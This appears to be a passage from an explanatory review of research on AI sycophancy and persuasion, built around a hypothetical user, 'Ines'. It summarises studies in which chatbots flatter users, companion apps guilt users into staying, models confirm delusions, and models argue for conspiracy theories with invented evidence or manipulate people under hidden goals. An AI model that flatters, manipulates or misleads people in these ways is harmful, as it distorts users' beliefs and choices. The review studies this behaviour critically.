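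If people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, a preference model trained on their choices learns to score agreeable answers slightly higher. A chatbot that only maximises this score will choose the more agreeable answer 100% of the time. Companies limit how far training can go in any one direction, but raters' mild preference for agreeable answers can still make a chatbot consistently agreeable.

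The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days of releasing it. The company later said that a new training reward based on users' ratings had weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests, and early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The update changed several things at once, so nobody can say exactly how much the ratings contributed.

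*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pressure in the training of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. The researchers assembled 360 prompts that invite a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, for example by ruling on whether she is a good person, and generated 32 answers to each. They then kept only the answer to each prompt that Anthropic's preference model scored highest. This model was meant to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, but the selected answers took over the user's judgement about as often as the full set did.

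Claude's users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations that might have distorted their beliefs, values or actions than to the average rated conversation. The risk is therefore probably greatest when a company trains on raw user approval, as OpenAI had begun to do.

### Taking Ines's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The researchers chose only posts with that verdict, so the human rate of siding with the writer is zero by design, and strangers on Reddit may judge more harshly than a sensible friend would. But the models also approved of deceptive, irresponsible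 or otherwise harmful actions in 47% of the answers that took a clear position, which is harder to excuse.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with an AI system over eight exchanges. Those who talked to an agreeable version felt more in the right than those who talked to a franker one, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, by half a point. In the other experiment, people read about somebody else's quarrel, imagined themselves in it and read a single answer from an AI system. The gaps were two to three times as large, presumably because people change their minds more easily about quarrels they weren't part of.

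Both experiments compared an agreeable chatbot with a frank one, but neither included a group that talked to nobody. The difference in results could therefore mean that flattery made people stubborn or that frankness made them conciliatory. Either way, the chatbot's manner affected how people saw the same kind of quarrel. Participants reported only what they intended to do, right afterwards, so it is unclear how many apologies the agreeable chatbot prevented.

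People rated the agreeable system's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites these results, published in *Science* in 2026, as a reason to treat sycophancy as a threat to users' psychological and social safety and not just a technical fault. The agreeable system was also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or their side of it. Ines could have asked her brother about the bank's risky fund, and if a chatbot makes her slower to ring him, she loses someone who might have corrected its other advice.

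### A slant nobody chose

A chatbot can also shift opinions when the user has expressed none. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia's accounts, and others read GPT-4o's. All the accounts were factually accurate. The participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

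| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, writing as a historian and teacher | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, with liberal opinions in its instructions | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, with conservative opinions in its instructions | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default account therefore moved readers half as far as a deliberately liberal one. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average reader of the default account was more liberal than about 56% of the people who had read Wikipedia. GPT-4o's accounts of similar events also tended to have a liberal slant, even when the researchers left out the instruction to write as a historian.

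However, when Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they could not detect an effect of the default account in any group, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect. This makes the overall result less certain but doesn't refute it, because small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups. The comparison also treats Wikipedia as neutral. If Wikipedia leans conservative on strikes, GPT-4o's account may have been the fairer of the two.

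According to the AlphaGalileo press release *AI's hidden bias*, the effects are "modest but could compound" in people who often ask chatbots for facts, but the experiment didn't test whether they compound. The studies of repetition suggest that hearing the same claim again has less effect each time, although a chatbot with a consistent lean would apply that lean to a new subject every day.

A slant may have more effect when people read a summary instead of the evidence. UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?* describes an experiment in which people read either product reviews or a language model's summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews. The stakes were low because nobody had to spend their own savings. But if Ines asks a chatbot what 400 customers think of a fund,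 she won't see any complaints the chatbot leaves out.

### Long goodbyes

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance and can make people less lonely. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what these apps do when a user wants to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five apps, an average of 37.4% of replies pressed the user to stay, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. In some replies the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon, and in others it hinted at a secret or said it would suffer. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, never did this, so a companion doesn't have to behave this way.

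De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on 1,161 adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Those who got a plain farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. Those who got "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When the companion pretended to grab the user's arm, people stayed 63 seconds. They stayed because they were curious or annoyed, and the researchers found no sign that enjoyment or guilt played a part. In a sample of those who wrote back to a manipulative farewell, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

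These tactics changed people's behaviour for about a minute, while they used a companion app that was new to them. That brief change doesn't show that anyone came to want something different. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, so they may not even be good for business.

It is also unclear whether anyone intended them. The companies earn more when people stay longer, and some may have designed or trained their apps to keep people talking. But on three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Some of these may have been possessive because their creators wrote them that way, or because the language model was trained on a lot of romantic fiction.

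The effects of months of attachment are harder to study. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI systems, and neither found a lasting benefit to psychological health.

### Learning an AI's mistakes

People can pick up an AI system's errors without any flattery, affection or argument. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

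The network exaggerated the bias because this made its predictions more accurate. Suppose the answers are random except that 53% of them are "more sad". A network that predicts "more sad" at random 53% of the time will match about 50.2% of the answers, since 0.53² + 0.47² = 0.502, while one that always predicts "more sad" will match 53%. When the researchers trained a network on answers like these, it predicted "more sad" every time.

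New participants then judged 300 sets of faces, and after judging each set they saw the first network's answer. They said "more sad" 50% of the time before they saw any of the network's answers, and 61% of the time by the last block of trials. They answered first on each set, so they weren't simply copying the network.

Glickman and Sharot ran the same test with answers from people instead of the network, and sometimes misled participants about which they were seeing:

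| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Rise in "more sad" answers (percentage points) | Switched after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 32.7% |
| AI | Another person | 3.9 | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 31.8% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 (no clear effect) | 11.3% |

People often deferred to answers labelled "AI", whoever had produced them. But they picked up more bias when the answers actually came from the network. This may be partly because the human answers, 55% of which were "more sad", were less biased to begin with.

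In a different task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points on average raised their estimates by about two points, while an accurate algorithm reduced their errors from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large. So people can learn from a biased system without realising how much it has influenced them.

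A commercial system had a similar effect. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, people chose a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. The choices of a group that looked at abstract patterns hardly changed. The researchers don't know how long these effects last. Few people have firm views about dots or blurred impressions of faces, so the results may not carry over to beliefs they care about.

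### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues estimated how often ordinary conversations might weaken people's control over their own lives, which laboratory tasks can't show. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that might lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really theirs, or to actions that didn't fit their values. These correspond roughly to changes of belief, preference and behaviour.

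A severe risk of false belief, as when Claude confirmed a delusion or made up facts, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks to values and to actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Some of them wrote, "It wasn't me." The researchers found no clear case of changed values that week, but few people would notice or mention such a change within a single conversation.

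The percentages are small, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false belief. Problems were also more common in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Where there was a risk of false belief, the most common cause was that users asked Claude to confirm something, Claude did, and they built on its answer. Claude rarely made things up outright. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those in which someone adopted a false belief got better ratings than average, while those in which someone acted against their values got worse ones. This may be because people can regret an action, such as sending a message, but don't notice when they hold a false belief.

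These rates may be too low, because most people who act on bad advice never come back to tell the chatbot, or too high, because a transcript can't show what the user would have believed anyway. The classifier is also only roughly accurate. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so calling a moderate case severe would count as a match. Problems became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but people may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

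### Memory, warmth and delusions

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and co-authors (2026) treat a chatbot's memory, warmth and agreement as settings that can alter what a user believes. In Ines's case, the chatbot agrees that her brother was wrong, and its warmth makes her more likely to trust that judgment and to come back. If it remembers the conversation, it may begin next week's by assuming that her brother treats her badly, repeating her own complaint to her as fact.

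An advantage of this framework is that researchers can change one setting at a time. Cheng and colleagues partly did this in the experiment where people read about a quarrel, making some answers sound human and others mechanical. Agreement affected people in both styles, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on warmth. There is less evidence on memory. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that this happened generally.

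The three settings may matter most to people at risk of psychosis. Since 2025, psychiatrists and journalists have described people who came to believe, during long conversations with chatbots, that they had a divine mission or had awakened a conscious machine. Some surviving transcripts show the chatbot encouraging the belief. Sharma and colleagues found similar conversations in which Claude, over dozens of exchanges, told users that their suspicions of surveillance were "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Some users who had adopted false beliefs then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators.

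It is much harder to tell whether a chatbot caused a delusion. Someone who is becoming ill may sleep badly, avoid friends and talk to a chatbot all night, in which case the long conversations are a symptom. Earlier mental illness, drug use or a recent crisis could also explain both the delusion and the heavy use. People also had delusions about radio and television long before they had them about AI.

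To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how often heavy users of chatbots develop delusions compared with similar people who don't use them. Nobody has a reliable figure. Roughly 25 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. If the 700 million people who use AI systems every week have an average risk, about 175,000 of them will develop one each year even if chatbots have no effect, and many will have discussed their beliefs with a chatbot. Case reports therefore can't show whether chatbots have made psychosis more common. Even an increase of 10%, or 17,500 people a year, would be hard to notice without a proper comparison. But there is good evidence that chatbots sometimes agree with delusions when they should urge people to get help, which is dangerous even if the illness came first.

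### When the assistant does what Ines wants

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that building AI systems to do only what their users intend isn't enough, because an obedient system can still change what its user intends. Researchers who aim for obedience often treat a person's intentions as a fixed standard outside the system. But people form their intentions in response to their surroundings, which now include the system.

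For example, Ines asks an assistant to suggest three places for a holiday. She picks the quiet one by the sea, so the next year it suggests three quiet places by the sea. The assistant has followed her wishes each time and told her nothing false. After ten years she may say that she has never liked cities, when she has actually stopped thinking about them.

Mitelut and colleagues' boldest claim, that a system which tries to satisfy people will tend to change what they want, is close to Carroll and colleagues' argument about Bob and has the same gaps. But they also make a claim that doesn't depend on the system gaining anything from the change. In their simulations, truthful AI systems that coerced nobody could still drastically change simulated people's values, even when the systems' influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences.

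Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose random events push Ines's taste for risk up or down by one unit each day, while her assistant always pushes it up by 0.1 units a day. The random pushes partly cancel out, so after *n* days they will typically have moved her by about √*n* units, while the assistant will have moved her by 0.1 × *n*. After 100 days both effects are about 10 units, and from then on the assistant's is typically larger. If the assistant pushes by only 0.01 units a day, the two effects take 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to become equal.

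The calculation assumes that no push ever wears off and that the other influences don't favour either direction. Both assumptions exaggerate the assistant's influence. Many effects of persuasion fade within weeks, and having to pay rent each month makes Ines more cautious again. To support the claim about real people, researchers would have to show that small changes from everyday use persist and mostly go in the same direction.

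### Books, friends and search engines

A natural objection is that none of this is new. Ines could have read a newspaper that shares her politics, or described the quarrel to a friend who always takes her side. A search engine also determines what she sees first. Society has tolerated all of these, and most people still seem to think for themselves.

Much of this is right. A shift of 0.14 standard deviations may well be small compared with the effect of reading a partisan newspaper for years. Relying on others isn't a fault in itself, and Sharma and colleagues don't count trusting a good doctor as a loss of control, or forgetting how to navigate by the stars because you have GPS. The dot experiment shows that an accurate system improves people's judgement. Someone whose friends all believe in conspiracy theories might be better off asking a chatbot.

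But Ines can't read in a newspaper that she was right, because its writers haven't heard about the quarrel. A friend can tell her so, but the friend may also know her brother, and will probably lose patience when she tells the story for the fourth time. A search engine usually gives her several sources that disagree, while a chatbot tends to give her one answer in a confident voice. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, the most direct comparison between people and machines, participants picked up a bias from the network that they didn't pick up from one another.

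The number of people who share a source also matters. If a million people each ask a different friend about a strike, some friends will lean left and others right, and much of this will cancel out. If they all ask the same chatbot, its slant will push them all the same way. Wikipedia has a similar reach, but anyone can read an article, see who changed it and argue about it in public. Ines was happy with what the chatbot said about her brother, and nobody else can read it to dispute it.

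## How much AI conversations change beliefs and decisions in experiments

Experimenters can estimate how much conversations with a chatbot change a group of people by randomly choosing who has one. They can't measure the effect on any one person. Nobody can know, for example, what Ines would have thought of her brother, or of the bank's funds, if she had never talked to a chatbot. Several large experiments since 2025 have used random assignment to test step 3 of the argument, that AI systems can change people at least as well as other people can.

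### How such an experiment works

Suppose 2,000 people rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree that the government should build a high-speed railway. A computer randomly assigns half of them to a chatbot told to argue for the railway, and the other half to one that discusses a nonpolitical topic. Everyone then rates the statement again. If the first group's average rises from 50 to 61 and the second group's from 50 to 51, the effect of the conversation is 10 points, because the second group's rise of one point would have happened without the arguments. Some researchers ask again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains.

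An average change of 10 points can mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 while the rest didn't move.

### Facts beat stories

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), which Simon cites, reports the largest set of these experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still keep their fee, but on average they stayed for seven, which took nine minutes. The average version of the chatbot moved them by 9.4 points. GPT-4o moved people 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word message it had written.

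The researchers varied the chatbot in several ways to find out what made it persuasive:

| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A second program that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same program with commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
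| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the conversation to the person | 0.4 |

Tailoring had only a small effect, although many people expect AI to persuade by finding each person's weaknesses. The chatbots had information about what participants thought about the issue and why, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. They did not have months of private conversations, as a companion app might, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect there.

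Burtell and Woodside predicted that picking the best of several drafts would be one of AI systems' advantages. Doing this raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older version of GPT-4o. People can therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large AI company's help or safeguards.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, the exchange of personal stories that had worked in door-to-door conversations in Miami, did worse than the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

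An automated fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the chatbots that made the most claims were less accurate. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of accurate ones.

The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company that trained a chatbot to persuade would get more false claims even if it didn't ask for them. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that such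 a company could combine the most effective settings to move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30% of the chatbot's claims would be inaccurate.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

### Voters in three countries

Most people have no firm opinion on many of those 707 issues, but they do have opinions about who should run the country. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* at the same time, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random.

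In the United States, the chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. Even the American effects were larger than those usually found for video advertisements. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

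These results can be reconciled with the campaign experiments, which measured votes rather than movement on a scale of candidate preference. Kalla and Broockman estimated that contact late in a campaign changes about one vote in 800. A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale where 100 is the most pro-Harris score will still vote for Trump. The shifts were also smallest in the United States, as one would expect where voters had heard the most about both candidates.

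Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. The experiments therefore tested open advocacy, and participants had more reason to be on guard than Ines did. The chatbots also made false claims despite instructions to be truthful, and made more when arguing for some candidates than for others.

### Champions and canvassers

Step 3 compares AI systems with people, so testing it requires skilled human persuaders. Those recruited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* included 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking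 to a human or a machine. The paper's four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

| Persuader | Effect of the human persuaders (points) | Lead of the AI systems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

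Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a person. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which may have been chance.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write messages as short and slow as the debaters'. It normally sent 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI wins by supplying more information. Across their groups of persuaders, the number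 of claims predicted the effect very well.

This can't be the whole explanation, however. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, to a total of fewer than five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and did no better. Length and speed may matter in their own right, for instance because a long, instant answer looks expert or leaves the reader no time to think of objections. The rules of the chat also held the human persuaders back a little, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply.

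The advantage is still real, because chatbots also write that fast outside the laboratory. The part of step 3 about skill now has good support for written conversations between strangers. The result might be different in person, or when the listener already trusts the speaker.

In the last experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Their conversations raised the average gift by about 7p, compared with a conversation about something else. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what donations achieve, raised it by about 21p. The stakes were tiny, but giving away even £1 is a bigger commitment than reporting an opinion on a slider.

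The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, 2,782 of the participants answered again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, participants got a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the human conversations had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

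An effect of two points after most of a year is large for a conversation of about 14 minutes, but a persuader who wanted to change someone permanently would need a much larger one. They would have to talk to the person repeatedly. An assistant that people use every day can do that, but these experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### Arguing for a falsehood

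If AI systems persuade by making claims that people can't check as they read, true conclusions may have no advantage over false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. The researchers' fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false.

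| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The chatbots were about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at refuting it, except for the version that had to be accurate. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. However, large changes in belief were more common among people who heard arguments against a theory. In the first study, 16% of them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour.

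Costello and colleagues then told the misled participants what had happened and had a second chatbot correct the false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The person who worried about chemicals from aircraft ended at 10%. So people had not become attached to their new beliefs. But the correction came within minutes, addressed the claims they had just heard, and came with an admission that the first chatbot had misled them. Ines is unlikely to get such a correction from her bank. The result could also mean, less reassuringly, that people who are unsure go along with whichever chatbot they talked to last.

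Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success in promoting the theories by almost two-thirds. In about 15% of these conversations, it didn't argue for the theory at all, and often started setting out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, it still had about 64% of its usual effect, although only about 6% of its claims were false, compared with 23% without the instruction. It selected true facts that sounded suspicious and left out the facts that explained them. The second version of Ines's conversation with the bank, in which every line would pass a fact-check, uses the same method, and this experiment shows that it works on real people.

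A fourth commercial model, GPT-5.2, promoted the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations in which the researchers told it to. It mostly argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. The other three models usually complied. The researchers had allowed all four to invent evidence, and the share of false claims was 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. How easily someone can use a chatbot to mislead people therefore depends a good deal on its developer's choices.

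In the same study, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The researchers didn't let them publish anything. When the chatbot had argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, the share rose by about 9 points, which could be chance, even though participants' private belief had moved by more than 20 points. Perhaps people are more careful when their reputation is at stake. The result supports Mercier's view that people don't always act on what they say they believe.

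### Tactics that added little

The experiments described so far tested how well chatbots argue, sometimes dishonestly. Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation directly by counting the manipulative tactics a chatbot used and measuring what people then did. Their nine studies had 10,101 participants in the UK, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investments and food supplements.

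In each study, two groups talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to promote one option. With one group, it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and with the other, not to deceive participants or invent information. A third group turned over cards with one-sided arguments for the option instead of talking to an AI system. Comparing this group with the other two shows how much a conversation adds to the effect of reading one-sided arguments. In the investment studies, participants divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a steady fund and a risky one, much as Ines did.

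These are the shares of each group who changed sides, among those who had leaned the other way, and who afterwards committed themselves to something:

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments: moved most of the money to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investments: staked a real bonus on their choice | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
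| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave part of a bonus to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Supplements: changed preference | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Supplements: gave up part of a bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Behaviour changed less than opinion. The chatbot raised the share of people who moved most of their money by 27 to 30 percentage points, but raised the share who staked a bonus by only 8 to 10 points. The differences in gifts to campaigns and payments for supplements are small enough that they could be due to chance. Staking the bonus is also an imperfect measure of the chatbot's influence, because participants staked it on their own final split between the funds. Someone who ignored the chatbot but enjoyed thinking about investments might have staked it too.

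The chatbot used at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to use them and in 8.8% without that instruction. These figures come only from the paper's studies of public policy. They are rough because another language model identified the tactics, and it was right about 95% of the time on clear cases but only 57% of the time on difficult ones.

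The lower figure, 8.8%, can also be misleading because it measures crude pressure, and a chatbot can mislead someone without using any. The chatbot was hiding its goal in both groups, so the covert-influence account could count much more of what it said as manipulation.

When the chatbot used more than three times as many tactics, almost the same number of people changed sides on policy. Sabour and colleagues had found the same with purchases, where a chatbot with a hidden objective did as much harm without a list of psychological tactics as with one. Both versions of the chatbot gave people plenty of one-sided information, which may account for most of the effect. Some tactics may also backfire. When Akbulut and colleagues compared individual conversations, people were less likely to come round to the chatbot's view if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it had blamed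 some group of people or cast doubt on other sources of information.

These comparisons can't show cause and effect, because the researchers didn't assign individual tactics at random. A chatbot may appeal to guilt only after its arguments have failed, in which case the people who are hardest to persuade will receive the most appeals to guilt. The researchers also made many of these comparisons without adjusting for how many they made, and had to revise the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

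Supplements were an exception, where the version with tactics clearly changed more minds. But the version without tactics did no better than the cards, and participants found it repetitive and unhelpful. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in caution about health made its advice dull. If so, the instruction to manipulate may have worked partly by making the advice livelier.

Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. Indian participants, for example, were more willing to commit money on policy and health, but fewer of them became more convinced of the view they already leaned towards. The other experiments used mostly British, American, Canadian and Polish participants, so their figures may not hold elsewhere.

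### Did the participants mean it?

People in an experiment sometimes guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has just spent ten minutes with a chatbot that praised a railway may rate the railway higher to be polite. If politeness added 5 points to everyone's rating after such a conversation, it would account for half of a typical effect.

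Politeness can explain only part of these results. It should affect people who talked to a debater as much as people who talked to a machine, so it can't account for the gap between them. It is also an unlikely reason for people to give away money, or to hold a slightly different opinion of a policy most of a year later. In the conspiracy experiments, participants faced the same pressure to please when asked whether they believed a theory and whether they would spread it, yet those who reported more belief mostly did not say they would spread it. Akbulut and colleagues also disguised the purpose of their investment studies by telling participants that they were testing a new financial platform.

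A bigger limitation is that nearly all the participants had signed up to do online studies for money, and people who would never sign up may react differently. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, in either direction, while people who used it often changed theirs less. If familiarity makes people harder to persuade, the effects may shrink as more people use chatbots. But frequent users may have been harder to persuade before they started using AI, and an experiment that only compares them with other people can't rule that out.

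The topics also made persuasion easier than it might be on other subjects. The debaters picked the ten policies they thought they could argue best, and the conspiracy theories were deliberately chosen so that people were undecided about them. A person has little to lose by changing her mind about high-speed rail. Ines's savings matter more to her, so she might check what she is told about them more carefully, though she also knows less about funds than about her town's trains.

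### From beliefs to goals

None of the main measures in these experiments separates what people believe from what they want. If someone's support for a fuel tax rises from 40 to 55, she may have learned that such taxes reduce pollution more than she thought, or she may have come to care more about pollution. Since the number of factual claims predicts the size of the shift, most of it is probably a change of belief. The change in donations was probably also mostly a change of belief, because Claude had told people what their money would buy. A lasting change in how much they cared about children's charities should have shown up when they got the second £1, and it didn't, though one small choice is a weak test.

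The experiments therefore provide little evidence for or against the view that AI systems will be driven to change what people want, because Alice's assistant and Bob's recommender don't work through ten-minute persuasive conversations. A direct test would have to last longer and hold beliefs fixed.

An experiment could test whether AI assistants change people's taste for risk. Researchers would recruit people who want help with their money and give each of them an assistant for three months. All the assistants would answer questions accurately, but half, chosen at random, would also speak warmly of taking chances, and the other half of security. None would discuss how particular investments will do. A month after the assistants are gone, everyone would choose between $40 for certain and a coin toss for $100, and the researchers would pay some of them what they chose. Because the odds are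 known, a false belief about the market couldn't explain a difference between the groups. If the people whose assistants favored taking chances chose the coin toss more often, their taste for risk would have changed.

The researchers could repeat the choice after a year to see whether the change had lasted. They could also tell people which option their assistant had favored and ask whether they would like to undo its effect. Someone who says no may have learned something about herself, or she may be as satisfied as Bob was after his conversion. The researchers couldn't tell which from her answer alone.

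Such an experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. In the follow-up to the comparison with debaters and canvassers, roughly two-thirds of the people who had discussed policy came back. At that rate, the researchers would have to start with about 2,300 people per group. An ethics committee might allow the experiment, because caution and boldness are both reasonable attitudes to money, and most people hear friends recommend each in any given month.

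## Whether AI persuasion works outside experiments

Nearly everyone in the experiments on chatbot persuasion had agreed to talk about a subject that someone else had chosen. At home, a person might use an assistant for two months without mentioning politics. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) draws on the political scientist John Zaller's view that a message persuades people only if they receive it and then accept it. Most experiments pay people to receive the message and measure whether they accept it. To find out what happens in ordinary life, researchers have to let people avoid the message.

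### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

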